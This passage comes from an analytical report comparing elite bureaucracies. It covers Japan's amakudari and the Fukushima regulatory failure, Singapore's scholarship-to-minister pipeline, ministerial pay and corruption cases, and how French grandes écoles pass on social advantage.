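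A former member of the division said that staff still thought of a job at a national university as an ordinary transfer because the universities had been part of the ministry until 2004. That might explain the first few cases, but not several years of using a retired colleague as a go-between. The commission took eight years to uncover the scheme, but the ministry's top official lost his job over its findings, which is more than most of the French checks on departing officials have achieved.

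The rules also have gaps. Officials may not seek work with companies under their authority, but this ban covers only their latest post. Incerti found four officials who had gone straight from the Financial Services Agency, which supervises banks, to the small credit associations it regulates.

### Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. Parliament appointed an independent commission, led by the physician Kurokawa Kiyoshi, and gave it the authority to demand evidence. In its 2012 report, the commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. The regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could knock out all power there, but TEPCO had not protected the plant and the regulators had not forced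 it to.

The commission described this as regulatory capture. The safety agency was part of METI, which also promoted nuclear power, much as France's inspectors worked inside the Industry ministry until 2006. The agency depended on the power companies for much of its technical knowledge. METI officials also had a history of taking jobs at those companies. A former head of METI's energy agency joined TEPCO as an adviser in January 2011, months after leaving office, and resigned that April amid public criticism.

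Incerti notes that scholars and government reports have blamed amakudari for Fukushima and for other failures, such as Japan's HIV-contaminated blood scandal. Amakudari probably contributed to the accident, but we can't tell from the accident how much, because an agency inside METI that relied on the companies' experts might have been just as lenient even if no official had hoped for a job at TEPCO. In 2012 Japan dealt with the more obvious conflict of interest, the regulator's position inside METI, by moving nuclear safety to a new authority outside the ministry.

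### METI's return to industrial policy

After the 1980s METI largely stopped promoting particular industries, partly because the United States complained that this was unfair. It has resumed since about 2020, mainly because Japan's leaders worry about depending on China and about the decline of Japan's chip industry. The government has subsidised a factory in Kumamoto run by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, whereas in 1952 MITI was trying to keep foreign carmakers out. Senior politicians now have more control than in the 1950s, partly because a 2014 reform lets the prime minister's office vet top appointments.

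METI has also backed Rapidus, a new Japanese company that plans to mass-produce advanced chips in Hokkaido from 2027. Eight companies invested about ¥7.3 billion when it started in 2022, and by 2025 the government had promised about ¥1.7 trillion. Rapidus makes its own chips, so it should control its costs better than the YS-11's maker, which relied on six subcontractors. But it is again a single national company funded mostly by public money, and its first private shareholders had little to lose if it failed.

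METI needs capable people to judge bets of this size, and Japanese ministries are finding them harder to recruit and keep. Officials told Incerti that graduates of the best universities increasingly choose finance and technology companies, or leave government early because of the pay. In a 2022 government survey, the most common reasons officials in their twenties and thirties gave for wanting to leave were low pay and the hope of a job with better prospects. Ending amakudari would remove one of the few financial rewards for staying. Higher salaries would be a more honest replacement because taxpayers could see what they were paying, but they would cost money immediately.

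The normal retirement age is rising in steps from 60 to 65, which should reduce the need for second careers. It also means ministries must find work for more senior staff, and one has reportedly created new offices just for its staff over 60. Endō Hiromichi, who left the education ministry in his thirties, thinks retiring officials should use recruitment agencies and job websites like everyone else. That would probably work well for a METI bureau chief, but Incerti's figures suggest that an official from the forestry service would get far fewer offers.

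## How does Singapore turn scholarship holders into administrators and ministers?

Japan's ministries are losing young graduates to companies that pay better. Singapore's government avoids much of this problem by choosing many of its future administrators at about 18, paying for their degrees and requiring several years of work in return. The most successful reach the top of the civil service in their forties. Some then join the People's Action Party (PAP), which has governed since 1959, and become ministers on about S$1 million (Singapore dollars) a year. Officials often become politicians in Singapore, whereas most of the French and Japanese officials described so far worked under politicians.

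### Selection and the bond

The Public Service Commission (PSC), a constitutional body, awards the most prestigious government scholarships. Its former chairman Eddie Teo described the selection process in a 2015 talk, published by IPS Commons as *Lee Kuan Yew's Public Service*. Before the interview, candidates spent three to four hours with a psychologist and took two psychometric tests. Teo said the commission gave far more weight to school assessments and psychological reports than to exam results, and turned down people with perfect grades who lacked leadership or empathy. Grades probably still determined who was considered, since he said the service wanted the top students from Singapore's schools.

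The commission awarded 61 scholarships in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Of these, 22 went to future general administrators, 29 to people entering professions such as engineering, law and teaching, nine to future military and police officers, and one to a master's student. Fifty-three recipients went abroad to study, mostly to Britain and the United States. The commission also arranged a partnership with France's École polytechnique.

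In return, PSC scholars promise to work for the government for four to six years, and those who study in English-speaking countries usually have the longest bonds. Anyone who leaves early must repay the scholarship with interest. Several years at an American university can cost far more than France charges a departing Polytechnique graduate, so the Singaporean bond is harder to buy out. Teo said very few people broke their bonds and that 80 to 85% stayed on after their six years.

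### The Administrative Service

Scholars on the general track normally start in a leadership programme that posts them to different agencies. After a few years, the commission can appoint the best of them to the Administrative Service, the top general-management career in the civil service. The commission found 17 candidates suitable in 2025. In 2021, when it also published the number of candidates, it accepted 20 of 31, according to its *Annual Report 2021*. The service had about 300 officers, some on the same pay bands as ministers, according to a speech published by the women's organisation AWARE (2012).

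Administrative officers change jobs every few years, so a future head of the transport ministry may have worked on health and trade. Their managers also estimate how high each officer could rise, using a method the civil service borrowed from the oil company Shell in the 1980s. Officers with high estimates get important jobs sooner. This lets the government test them early, but it can also make the estimates come true, because someone who has run a large division at 35 will look better qualified at 40 than a colleague who never had the chance.

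The highest post is permanent secretary, the official in charge of a ministry. Teo (2010), in *Where Have All Our Scholars Gone?*, counted 27 people at that grade, all but four of whom had been scholars. He thought this was about right, because people might doubt that promotion was on merit if all 27 had been scholars, and the scholarships would look like a waste of money if only a few had been.

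Teo's figures would look much the same if scholars were simply getting better opportunities. A better test would compare scholars with applicants who narrowly missed a scholarship but still joined the civil service. If the two groups did equally well in similar jobs, the selection at 18 would add little.

### What the commission still decides

The constitution gives the PSC power to appoint, promote, transfer and dismiss civil servants, but since 1995 the ministries' personnel boards have done most of the hiring and promotion. The commission kept control of entry to the Administrative Service and of promotion to the senior grades. Since 2018 statutory boards, which are public bodies with their own legal powers, have also needed the commission's agreement to appoint a chief executive. In 2025 the commission approved 12 new chief executives and renewed the terms of 12 others.

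The Administrative Service therefore does not formally choose its own members. Serving civil servants cannot sit on the commission, whose current chairman came from Shell, but former officials can. Teo had spent 35 years in the public service before he chaired it, and as chairman he judged 18-year-olds partly on whether they would fit in. The French corps had more control over their members' careers, while a Singaporean officer depends on a central system that can move anyone to another ministry.

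### From official to minister

Jeffrey Siow's career is an example of this route. He spent 24 years in the public service, according to *Politics 'more direct, personal way' of public service* (Hariz Baharudin, 2025). From 2017 to 2021 he was principal private secretary to the prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong, a job that Lawrence Wong, the current prime minister, had also held. Siow later became managing director of Enterprise Singapore, a statutory board, and then the second most senior official in two ministries at once. He resigned in March 2025, won a seat for the PAP in May and immediately became acting transport minister.

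By July 2026 Siow was a full minister and second minister for finance. Wong (2026), in *PM Lawrence Wong at the Press Conference*, said that Siow and other new office-holders had earned the confidence of "the civil servants they work with". Weber described ministers as amateurs who depend on expert officials, but such ministers are rare in this system. However, a minister who learned the job from these officials may be less likely to question the assumptions they share.

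The party approaches the people it wants to recruit. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *GE2025 resignations and new faces* counted six senior public servants who resigned within weeks of one another before the 2025 election. Wong (2026) told parliament in *PM Lawrence Wong on Government's Response to 2026 Review of Salaries* that he had asked several senior permanent secretaries to enter politics and that all of them had refused. Some earned more than ministers, and they would have had to give up secure careers to stand for election.

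Officials who stay out of politics may run a statutory board or one of the many companies in which the state holds a large stake. Permanent secretaries generally serve for no more than about ten years, and many then need another job before they are old. Former scholarship holders don't dominate business, though. When Teo looked at the heads of Singapore's 13 largest companies in 2010, only three had been scholarship holders.

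### The armed forces route

The armed forces have a parallel scheme. Seven of the 61 scholars in 2025 were future military officers, whom the forces train for command. Officers usually retire from the military in their forties or early fifties, and the best connected can move into several kinds of job. David Neo went straight from chief of army to acting minister in 2025. Dinesh Vasu Dash, who also entered politics that year, held civilian posts first. Stomp's *Everything you need to know about the 6 senior civil servants resigning* reports that he served for more than 25 years and became a brigadier-general, then moved to the health ministry in 2020 and later ran the agency that coordinates care for the elderly.

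Military experience doesn't always transfer well. Desmond Kuek, a former chief of defence force and permanent secretary, took over the train operator SMRT in 2012 after serious breakdowns. In 2017 a tunnel flooded because staff had neglected the pumps and falsified maintenance records, and the following month two trains collided. Kuek had inherited an ageing network, so these failures weren't all his fault, but they gave critics a reason to question the choice of a former general to run a railway.

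### How many ministers came this way?

The Prime Minister's Office's *The Cabinet* (2026) lists 21 people, including two acting ministers, as of 27 July 2026. Their published biographies show that 11 had been civil administrators or senior military officers.

| Earlier career | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Civil administration | 7 | Lawrence Wong, Gan Kim Yong, Ong Ye Kung, Chee Hong Tat, Jeffrey Siow, Sim Ann, Jasmin Lau |
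| Senior military officer | 4 | Lee Hsien Loong, Chan Chun Sing, Ng Chee Meng, David Neo |
| Other public service | 3 | Vivian Balakrishnan, Desmond Lee, Josephine Teo |
| Law, medicine or business | 7 | K Shanmugam, Grace Fu, Masagos Zulkifli, Indranee Rajah, Edwin Tong, Tan See Leng, Zaqy Mohamad |

Some careers are hard to classify. According to a Parliament of Singapore biography (2020), Gan won a government scholarship to Cambridge and joined the Administrative Service, but left for a steel company in 1989, long before he became a minister. Balakrishnan had held the country's top undergraduate scholarship, and was a doctor who ran a public hospital. Teo's 2010 figure of 13 scholars among 21 ministers isn't directly comparable because he counted scholarships rather than careers.

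Wong thinks the cabinet relies too heavily on the public service and would like more ministers who have run large businesses. Most of the leading ministers of the 1980s generation came from companies. Before the 2025 election he approached several chief executives, but none agreed to stand.

### Tying ministers' pay to top earners

In 1994 the government introduced a formula for ministers' salaries, hoping to attract able people and leave them no excuse for taking bribes. The Singapore government's white paper *Salaries for a Capable and Committed Government* (2012) traces the formula's history. The first version took the average income of the top four earners in each of six professions, 24 people in all, and subtracted a third. From 2000 the government used the median income of 48 people instead. By 2010 the formula gave almost S$2.6 million for a minister on the entry grade, MR4, but the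 actual salary was S$1.58 million.

Ministers' pay was a major grievance at the 2011 election, in which the PAP won 60% of the vote, its lowest share since independence. The prime minister appointed a committee to review ministers' salaries, and the government accepted its proposals and backdated them to May 2011. The changes cut an MR4 minister's salary by 31% to S$1.1 million, or by 37% counting the loss of a pension.

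The committee also wrote the formula still in use. It ranks the 1,000 highest-earning Singapore citizens by income, takes the median, and subtracts 40% to represent the sacrifice of public service. With a median of S$3 million, the calculation is:

S$3,000,000 × (1 − 0.40) = S$1,800,000

This is very close to the real figure for 2026. Chan (2026) said in *Ministerial Statement by Coordinating Minister for Public Services, Mr Chan Chun Sing* that the median had risen to slightly above S$3 million, and the government accepted S$1.8 million as the new benchmark from 15 October. It raised ministers' pay by up to 9% rather than moving straight to the benchmark, which takes an MR4 minister from S$1.1 million to about S$1.2 million. Wong expects most ministers who stay on that grade to reach about S$1.35 million, 75% of the benchmark and the bottom of the permitted range, by the end of the parliamentary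 term.

The prime minister's salary is twice the benchmark, so it rose from S$2.2 million to S$3.6 million. Wong has promised to give the increase to good causes for five years.

A minister's pay also depends on results. The benchmark assumes 20 months' pay a year, of which 13 are fixed. At S$1.1 million a year, the fixed part is S$715,000. A national bonus of up to six months' pay, or S$330,000, depends on unemployment, economic growth and the incomes of middle and lower earners. The prime minister decides each minister's grade and personal bonus, which gives ministers a financial reason to stay on good terms with him.

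The opposition Workers' Party objected to the new formula in 2012. The *WP's statement on the Ministerial Salary Review Committee's report* noted that the top 1,000 earners made up 0.06% of the workforce, and predicted that their incomes would generally rise much faster than everyone else's. That prediction now looks wrong. Chan reported that the benchmark had grown by about 3.6% a year since 2011, while the median worker's wage had grown by 4.3%.

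The party's other objection, that high earnings are a poor sign of political talent, is harder to test. Other opposition parties argued in September that pay should not be the main motive for public service, according to CNA's *Opposition parties criticise ministerial pay hike* (2026). The government says it only wants to keep pay from deterring good people. Yet the executives who turned Wong down were earning several times a minister's salary, and none told him that money was the reason. A 9% rise would probably not have changed their minds.

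### Elections

Ministers must be members of parliament, so every former official in the cabinet has had to stand for election. Most stand in group constituencies, where voters choose between whole teams of four or five candidates. Jasmin Lau, a former deputy secretary at the health ministry, entered parliament in 2025 on a team led by Lee Hsien Loong, a former prime minister, so voters could not reject her without also rejecting him.

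Senior politicians can also lose their seats under the same rule. In 2011 the Workers' Party won a group constituency for the first time and unseated the foreign minister, George Yeo, a former scholarship holder and brigadier-general. The pay cut that followed suggests the government took the election seriously, although it still held 81 of the 87 elected seats.

In 2025 the PAP won about 66% of the vote and 87 of 97 seats. Opposition MPs can question ministers and publicise mistakes, but they are far too few to block a law. Singapore's governing party has not changed since independence, so nobody knows how its administrators would behave under another one. Teo said some younger officials had begun to worry about this after 2011. He also thought the public would increasingly associate officials with the ruling party, because ministers now expect them to help explain government policy.

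### The corruption bureau and the Iswaran case

The Corrupt Practices Investigation Bureau (CPIB) investigates officials, politicians and private companies. It reports to the prime minister, but its director can ask the president for permission if the prime minister refuses to allow an investigation. In 2011 the opposition Singapore Democratic Party demanded that the bureau leave the Prime Minister's Office and be able to investigate ministers without the president's approval (*Peg ministers' salaries to poorest 20 percent*, 2011).

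The bureau's most important recent case concerned S. Iswaran, the transport minister, who had started out in the Administrative Service. In 2023 its director asked Lee for permission to investigate Iswaran, and Lee agreed the next day. Prosecutors later accused Iswaran of accepting gifts, including Formula One tickets, whisky and a trip to Doha on a private jet, from two businessmen. One of them, Ong Beng Seng, held the rights to the Singapore Grand Prix, which Iswaran helped to oversee.

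Prosecutors first charged Iswaran with corruption over some of the gifts, then replaced those charges with the lesser offence of accepting valuables, as an official, from people he dealt with at work. That offence does not require proof that he did anything in return. In September 2024 he pleaded guilty to four such charges and one of obstructing justice. He had obstructed justice by paying for his flight home from Doha only after he learned that investigators had seized the flight records. The judge sentenced him to twelve months in prison, although the prosecution had asked for six to seven.

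The case is good evidence that a senior minister can go to prison in Singapore, but weaker evidence that the system catches misconduct early, since the gifts went back to 2015 and investigators found the Doha trip while looking into something else. It also raises a problem for the argument that high pay keeps ministers honest, because the gifts were worth about S$400,000, less than five months of an entry-grade minister's salary. One case can't settle that argument, and The Star's *Ministers to get more pay* (2026) describes corruption among senior officials as rare.

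The bureau looked less forceful with Keppel Offshore & Marine, a rig builder belonging to a state-linked group. The company admitted paying bribes in Brazil and agreed in 2017 to penalties of US$422 million. In 2023 the bureau gave six former managers stern warnings. The government said there wasn't enough evidence to prosecute them, partly because important witnesses were abroad, but without a trial the public could not judge whether that was true.

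Lesser misconduct by civil servants goes to the PSC or to their own permanent secretaries. In 2025 the commission completed 37 serious cases, of which 18 ended in dismissal and one concerned corruption. The published figures omit the officials' ranks, so they can't show whether the commission is as strict with permanent secretaries as with junior staff.

### Press, information and democratic status

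The informed outsiders on whom Lupia and McCubbins's argument relies have less freedom and less information in Singapore than in most rich countries. Newspapers need a government permit, and the government can decide who holds the shares that control appointments at newspaper companies. The publisher of the main daily, *The Straits Times*, receives public money, and its first chairman after a 2021 reorganisation was a former minister. A 2019 law lets any minister order a website to carry a correction, though the recipient can appeal to the courts. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for journalists, ranked Singapore 123rd of 180 countries for press freedom in 2025.

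Singapore has no freedom of information law, and leaking official information is a crime. In 1994 a court fined five people over the early publication of an economic growth estimate. One was Tharman Shanmugaratnam, then an economist at the central bank, who later became finance minister and is now president. The case would still have discouraged other officials from talking to journalists.

The main democracy indices classify Singapore differently. Freedom House, an American organisation, calls it "partly free" and gave it 48 points out of 100 in 2025. The Economist Intelligence Unit calls it a "flawed democracy", while the Swedish-based V-Dem project calls it an "electoral autocracy", meaning that it holds multiparty elections without the freedoms that would make them fair. The classifications differ partly because the Economist's index includes how well the government functions, which is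 Singapore's great strength, while V-Dem's depends on elections and civil liberties.

The government replies that voters have a choice, that the opposition wins seats, and that foreign rankings apply Western ideas about the press to a small country with several ethnic and religious groups. Wong told parliament that ministers are ultimately accountable "to voters at the ballot box". The count is honest and voters can punish the PAP, as they did in 2011. But a fair election also requires that challengers can organise, find out what the government is doing and reach the public, and on these points V-Dem and Freedom House have the better argument. Singapore is useful evidence of how a state can select and train administrators, but it can't show that voters with a strong opposition and a free press would have kept the same group in charge for over sixty years.

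### Barr, Tan and the defence from results

The Australian historian Michael Barr doubts that Singapore's elite is as meritocratic as it looks. In *The Ruling Elite of Singapore* (2014), he described a network centred on the Lee family, in which personal connections and a shared background, often military, helped decide who rose. In his account, good credentials were necessary but not enough. This is hard to test with someone like Lee Hsien Loong, who won the top scholarship, did brilliantly in mathematics at Cambridge and was a brigadier-general at 32, but was also the prime minister's son. Barr's argument is more convincing about the people at the very top than about the hundreds of administrators below them, because a single family could hardly know them all.

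Kenneth Paul Tan, a Singaporean political scientist, accepts that the selection may be fair on its own terms. But he argues in *Meritocracy and Elitism in a Global City* (2008) that meritocracy tries both to give everyone an equal chance and to find the best people and reward them generously, and that these aims conflict. As the winners grow richer, they can prepare their children better for the next contest, while the official belief in merit makes the results look deserved. Tan also thinks that leaders who believe they have earned their position may stop listening to everyone else.

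Teo worried that public praise made some scholars "swollen-headed", and he agreed that the commission could not undo years of unequal schooling in a single interview. But he thought the inequality should be tackled in preschools and schools, because choosing weaker candidates at 18 would give the country worse administrators.

Defenders mostly cite the system's achievements. Singapore was fairly poor at independence in 1965 and is now one of the world's richest countries, most of its people live in good public housing, and Transparency International ranked it third in the world for low perceived corruption in 2024. Teo argued that without able officials the country would have disappeared soon after independence. Wong gives the smaller example of a gas terminal that opened on time and within budget. As head of the energy market authority, he had hired someone on a much higher salary than his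 own to build it.

A badly staffed government could not have produced these impressive results. But they are weaker evidence for the method of choosing people at 18 and making some of them ministers. Singapore also had a major port, heavy foreign investment and a stable government, and several of the ministers who led its early growth came from business, not through the scholarships.

Officials chosen through this system have also missed problems that outsiders saw. In March 2020 a small charity for migrant workers, who could not vote, warned that Covid-19 could spread quickly through their crowded dormitories. Within weeks it did, and dormitory residents made up more than nine in ten of the country's recorded cases that year. The government then organised mass testing and medical care, and very few of the workers died.

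## Do elite schools select ability or pass on privilege?

Kenneth Paul Tan worries that the winners of one contest in Singapore can prepare their children for the next. This worry was already old in France, where the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu made it central to *The State Nobility* (1989), his study of the grandes écoles, the selective schools that train much of the French elite. He argued that their examinations turn a family's advantages into a certificate that appears to reflect pure merit.

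Before 1789, French nobles passed on their titles directly. A modern finance inspector can't leave the post to a daughter, but can give her what Bourdieu called cultural capital: the knowledge, ways of speaking and familiarity with schools that children pick up at home and that teachers reward. She does well in class, enters a good preparatory course and passes the examination without cheating. The school gives her a title that lasts for life, and everybody, including her, attributes her success to talent. Bourdieu thought this made the system more secure than open inheritance, because even those who fail tend to accept the result.

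### Advantage before the examination and bias in it

Critics of elite schools make two complaints that need different remedies. One is that some candidates arrive better prepared. If a girl with a good tutor writes a better essay, an honest marker should give her a higher mark, so the remedy lies in the schools that prepare candidates. The other is that the examination is biased, because markers grade equally good work differently or because the papers reward polish that the job doesn't require, which would require changing the examination.

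Bourdieu thought elite schools did both. He and Monique de Saint Martin studied the record cards that a philosophy teacher had kept on pupils in a Paris preparatory class in the 1960s. The teacher's comments were harsher about pupils from humbler families than about others with similar marks. Anonymous papers stop a marker from knowingly judging candidates by their family background, but the marker may still prefer a style that some candidates learned at home. Hojo Yamazaki (2018), for example, treats command of French as a form of capital, and expects the children and grandchildren of immigrants to do worse in entrance examinations for lack of it.

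### Who enters the grandes écoles?

Bonneau, Charousset and colleagues used school and university records covering about 90% of French students in *Grandes Écoles* (2021). In 2016–17, 64% of students at the grandes écoles were children of executives and professionals, the most privileged group, which made up 23% of people their age. Children of manual workers and of parents outside the workforce made up 36% of the age group but 9% of the students. At Polytechnique, the École normale supérieure in Paris and the business school HEC, students from the most privileged group made up an average of 85%. Half the students at the most selective tenth of grandes écoles came from 8% of the country's lycées.

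To find out how much of this reflected school results, the researchers followed pupils for nine years from 2005–06, when they were about 15. Among the most privileged, 16% entered a grande école, compared with 1.6% of the least privileged. Written marks in French and mathematics at 15 accounted for 41% of that gap and where the pupils lived for another 9%, leaving half unexplained.

Many of these pupils never sat an examination, so the unexplained half doesn't measure bias in the examinations. Some didn't know the schools existed, couldn't afford the fees or thought such places weren't for them. A later brief from the same institute, IPP (2025), lists information, self-confidence and a pupil's school surroundings among the likely influences. At the most selective schools, the unexplained share was smaller, at a third. This counts in the examinations' favour, although a pupil's marks at 15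 already partly reflect their home background.

Economists can also check whether the same families keep sending children to these schools. In *Like Father, Like Child*, Benveniste (2021) collected the names of 224,264 students at ten leading schools, born between 1866 and 1995. The lists don't record students' parents, so the study used surnames to infer family ties. A student with a rare surname that also appears in the previous generation's lists probably had a graduate in the family, but a shared common surname such as Martin is weak evidence of a tie. Benveniste calculated this probability for each name from the number of graduates and births.

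Among people born since 1916, those whose fathers had attended one of these schools were 72 to 83 times as likely to be admitted as the rest of the population. These figures leave out Sciences Po, the Paris political science school, because it had trained about half the students in the sample. The ratio is so large partly because the schools admit so few people. If one in a thousand other children were admitted, a ratio of 80 would mean that 8% of graduates' children were. Graduates' children made up 13 to 17% of the students, so most places went to families new to these schools.

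The advantage of graduates' children has barely changed for a century, although earlier studies that classified students by their father's occupation found that access had become somewhat more equal. These findings can both be true because there are far more executives than there used to be, so their children are now a less exclusive group, while graduates' children remain a very small one. The advantage of aristocratic ancestry has shrunk more. Benveniste (2025), in *Noble Lineage and Inequalities in Access to Elite Education*, found that people with aristocratic ancestors were six to nine times as likely as others to enter these schools, down from eleven to fifteen times a century ago.

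Family continues to matter after graduation. AMSE's *Stéphane Benveniste*, a summary of the economist's research, describes a study of 103,309 graduates. The sons of political and business leaders were much more likely than their classmates to become such leaders themselves. An examination cannot explain this difference, because all the graduates had passed one.

### How a small gap becomes a large one

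Suppose 10,000 candidates from well-off families and 10,000 from poorer ones take the same exam. The two groups are equally able, but the well-off candidates are better prepared, so they average 55 marks while the poorer candidates average 50. In both groups the marks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of candidates score within 10 marks of their group's average.

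| Pass mark | Well-off candidates who pass | Poorer candidates who pass | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6,915 | 5,000 | 1.4 |
| 60 | 3,085 | 1,587 | 1.9 |
| 75 | 228 | 62 | 3.7 |

The five-mark gap is the same in every row, but a bell curve falls steeply at its upper end, so a small shift in the curve greatly changes how many people reach a high pass mark. Even though the marking here is perfectly fair, the well-off take nearly four-fifths of the places when the pass mark is 75.

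Now suppose that only 60% of the well-off and 40% of the poorer candidates register, and that those who do are typical of their group. At a pass mark of 75, about 137 well-off candidates and 25 poorer ones would get in, a ratio of 5.5.

### From Sciences Po to ENA

Those registration rates are close to real ones. Parodi, Périvier and Larat (2025), in *La voie étroite vers les sommets de la fonction publique*, matched ENA's records with those of Sciences Po's preparatory year for the examinations of 2016 to 2020. Of the 212 people who entered ENA through its main student examination, 153 had taken the preparatory year. Among preparatory students whose parents' jobs were known, 43% had two parents who were executives or professionals, compared with 5% of households generally.

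Among the preparatory students, 61% of those from well-off families registered for ENA that year, compared with 40% of those from modest families, defined as students who had received a means-tested grant and paid no fees. The figure for women from modest families was 30%. Some of them probably chose not to register because an extra year of study costs money and other public examinations offered better odds. Well-off candidates also made more attempts, and each extra attempt raised the odds of passing the written stage by about a third. The government removed the limit on attempts in 2021, and Parodi and colleagues want to restore it.

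The study then compared candidates who had done equally well in practice papers and taken a similar number of them. Among men, family background made almost no difference to the chance of passing the written stage. Women from modest families had 61% lower odds of passing than well-off women. If a well-off woman had a 16% chance, an equally prepared woman from a modest family would have about a 7% chance.

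The papers were anonymous, so markers could not have penalised these women for who they were. Parodi and colleagues suspect that the women felt more pressure or doubted that they belonged at ENA. The practice marks may also have been misleading, because students chose which practice papers to sit and could avoid their weak subjects. The difference between men and women was also barely statistically significant. The result justifies further investigation, but it doesn't prove that the examination was unfair.

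ENA was less exclusive than some of the schools that fed it. Bassères (2021) reported in *Préfiguration de l'Institut national du service public (INSP)* that about 33% of ENA's latest entrants had received means-tested grants as students, compared with 26% at Sciences Po and 12% at Polytechnique. ENA's separate examination for serving officials helped by bringing in more women and more people from modest backgrounds. These entrants made up about 40% of the classes from 2016 to 2022 but took only 19% of the places in the top corps, the Conseil d'État, the Cour des comptes and the Inspection des finances.

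### Women in the technical corps

The low share of women at Polytechnique does not seem to fully explain their shortage in the engineering corps. The school first admitted women in 1972, and they still make up fewer than one in five of its students. Sagot (2023), in *Genre et haute fonction publique*, reconstructed each year's intake from official notices, alumni directories and LinkedIn pages. Women's share of the Corps des Mines had stayed broadly below 20% since 1985, while their share of Polytechnique's classes had tripled.

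More than half the women who joined the Corps des Mines after 1990 came not through the main route from Polytechnique but through two others, with at most two or three places a year. One, for the École normale supérieure, is open to humanities students, so it draws on a group with more women. But the other recruits from engineering schools with about as few women as Polytechnique, and it still admitted a higher proportion of women than the main route.

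Sagot also looked at how Polytechnique students ranked the corps they wanted to join. Men often listed the Mines even when they had no chance of getting it, whereas women's lists stayed close to what they could expect. This may reflect a difference in confidence, but applications with no chance of success don't affect who gets in. Top places in the exit ranking probably matter more. About 8% of the men who applied to the corps finished in the top ten, compared with 5% of the women, and the Mines takes most of its recruits from the top ten.

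### Singapore and Japan

Two schools dominate Singapore's top scholarships. Singapore Policy Journal's *Rethinking Scholarship Diversity* counted the Public Service Commission's awards by school from 2007 to 2018. Raffles Institution won more than all other schools combined, excluding Hwa Chong Institution, which came second with about four times as many as the third-placed school. Polytechnics, which teach more practical courses, produced 22 scholars in those twelve years.

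The two schools' average share fell by only about 6% between 2007–11 and 2012–17. In 2018 the education minister told parliament that it had fallen from over 80% in 2007 to 60% in 2017. Both figures were correct, but those were the highest and lowest years of the period. Nine of the 93 award winners in 2019 were polytechnic graduates, which was a record, but one year is weak evidence of a trend.

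Many scholars then went on to the same few universities. Of 580 scholars over roughly the decade to 2012, 47% studied in Britain and 34% in the United States, and about one in five went to Oxford or Cambridge. Fewer than 100 of the 2,000 to 3,000 people who apply for a scholarship each year succeed. Raffles and Hwa Chong know how to prepare pupils for both the scholarship and the university application, while pupils elsewhere have to work out how to prepare on their own.

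These two schools choose their pupils largely by examination results, so they would produce many scholars even if the commission were fair. But children of high earners are over-represented at such schools, so privilege may help them before they sit the examination. In 2019 the commission began trying out game-based tests alongside its psychological ones. Singapore Policy Journal warns that these tests could favour privileged candidates even more, because well-off parents teach their children to talk confidently with adults. Poor families can at least prepare for examinations by buying past papers.

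In Japan, the University of Tokyo has played a similar part. Its graduates held most of the top posts in the ministries for decades after the war. In 1992 the prime minister, Miyazawa Kiichi, himself a Tokyo graduate, wanted to bring the university's share of elite recruits below half. In 2015, more than a quarter of the people who passed the main examination for senior-track officials came from the university (about 460 of roughly 1,700). In spring 2024, less than a tenth did (189 of 1,953).

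That overstates the fall, since some Tokyo students now sit a separate autumn examination. The fall is probably due more to better-paid jobs elsewhere than to ministries becoming more open to people from poorer families, so it doesn't show that the elite has lost its advantages.

### Are examinations still better than patronage?

The best defence of anonymous exam papers is that a minister can't use them to help a friend, such as the hospital manager whom a French government put into the Cour des comptes. Patronage can also make government worse. The economist Guo Xu found that governors of British colonies performed worse while they had social ties to the minister in charge of appointments. The difference disappeared after a 1930 reform removed the minister's discretion.

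Less formal selection doesn't necessarily help poorer candidates either. The United States has no national entrance examination, and its universities read personal essays and have often favoured the children of alumni and donors. Research that Benveniste cites found that children from the richest 1% of American families were 77 times as likely as those from the poorest fifth to attend one of twelve leading colleges. The French ratio is based on a different comparison, so the two can't show which country is worse.

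The case for anonymous examinations is convincing when the alternative is patronage. The case that those who succeed are the ablest people in the country is much weaker, because an examination compares only those who sit it. It seems sensible to keep the anonymous papers while doing more to widen the range of people who prepare and register for them.

### Does narrow recruitment change policy?

Bassères argued that officials from varied backgrounds would make better decisions, and Singapore Policy Journal warned that scholars who had never been poor could misjudge what the state asks of people who need help. Both ideas are plausible, but neither publication tested them.

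Some of the better evidence comes from another study, in which Xu compared Indian districts run by British officers with those run by Indian officers during the 1918 influenza pandemic. Death rates were lower under the Indian officers, apparently because they responded more actively. The British were foreign rulers, so the result may not apply to a Parisian official governing Brittany.

Training and career can also matter more than social background. A miner's son who has spent ten years at Polytechnique and in the Corps des Mines may think about reactors much as his classmates do. Recruiting more scholars from poor Singaporean families would not necessarily have helped the government foresee the Covid-19 outbreak in the migrant workers' dormitories, since those families didn't live there either. To find out whether background affects decisions, researchers would need to compare officials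 from different backgrounds in similar posts, and very little work of that kind exists for the elites in this report. Fairness is a stronger argument for wider recruitment, because it doesn't depend on whether policy would change.

### What the special entry routes have changed

France has been trying to widen recruitment since at least 2001, when Sciences Po created a separate admissions route for pupils from schools in poor areas. The route admitted about 100 students a year, out of more than 1,500. Other schools set up tutoring schemes and new entrance routes, but Bonneau and colleagues found that the social mix of the grandes écoles hardly changed between 2006 and 2016. Most of these schemes were too small to affect the total, and few were properly evaluated.

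In 2021 the government launched a larger programme, "Talents", which pays for preparatory classes for students on low incomes and some unemployed people, and gives them a grant and a tutor. Students from certain classes can also enter a separate competition for ENA's successor, the INSP, and four other public service schools. These candidates take the same papers as everyone in the main student examination and face the same jury (Herouin-Léautey, 2025, *Proposition de loi (n° 763 rect.) visant à proroger le dispositif d'expérimentation*). They compete with one another for a number of places equal to 10–15% of those in the main examination. An association challenged the scheme as a breach of equal access to public jobs, but in July 2021 the Conseil d'État found that its objections were not serious enough to send to the Constitutional Council.

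By 2026 there were 102 preparatory classes. *Plan Talents du service public*, a review by the government's civil service directorate (DGAFP), reports that they had taught more than 7,000 students and that nearly a third had passed a public service examination at the end of the course. Most of those examinations lead to more ordinary jobs than the INSP does. President Macron announced 200 more places for that autumn and raised the grant from €4,000 to €5,000 a year. The programme has also opened competitions for the technical corps, including the Mines.

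The INSP runs three of the classes with another school, and more than half their students pass an examination for a senior or middle-ranking post. INSP's *Bilan 2022* compares this with 29% for Talents classes nationally. Students in the INSP classes are chosen from many more applicants, though, so they may have been stronger from the start.

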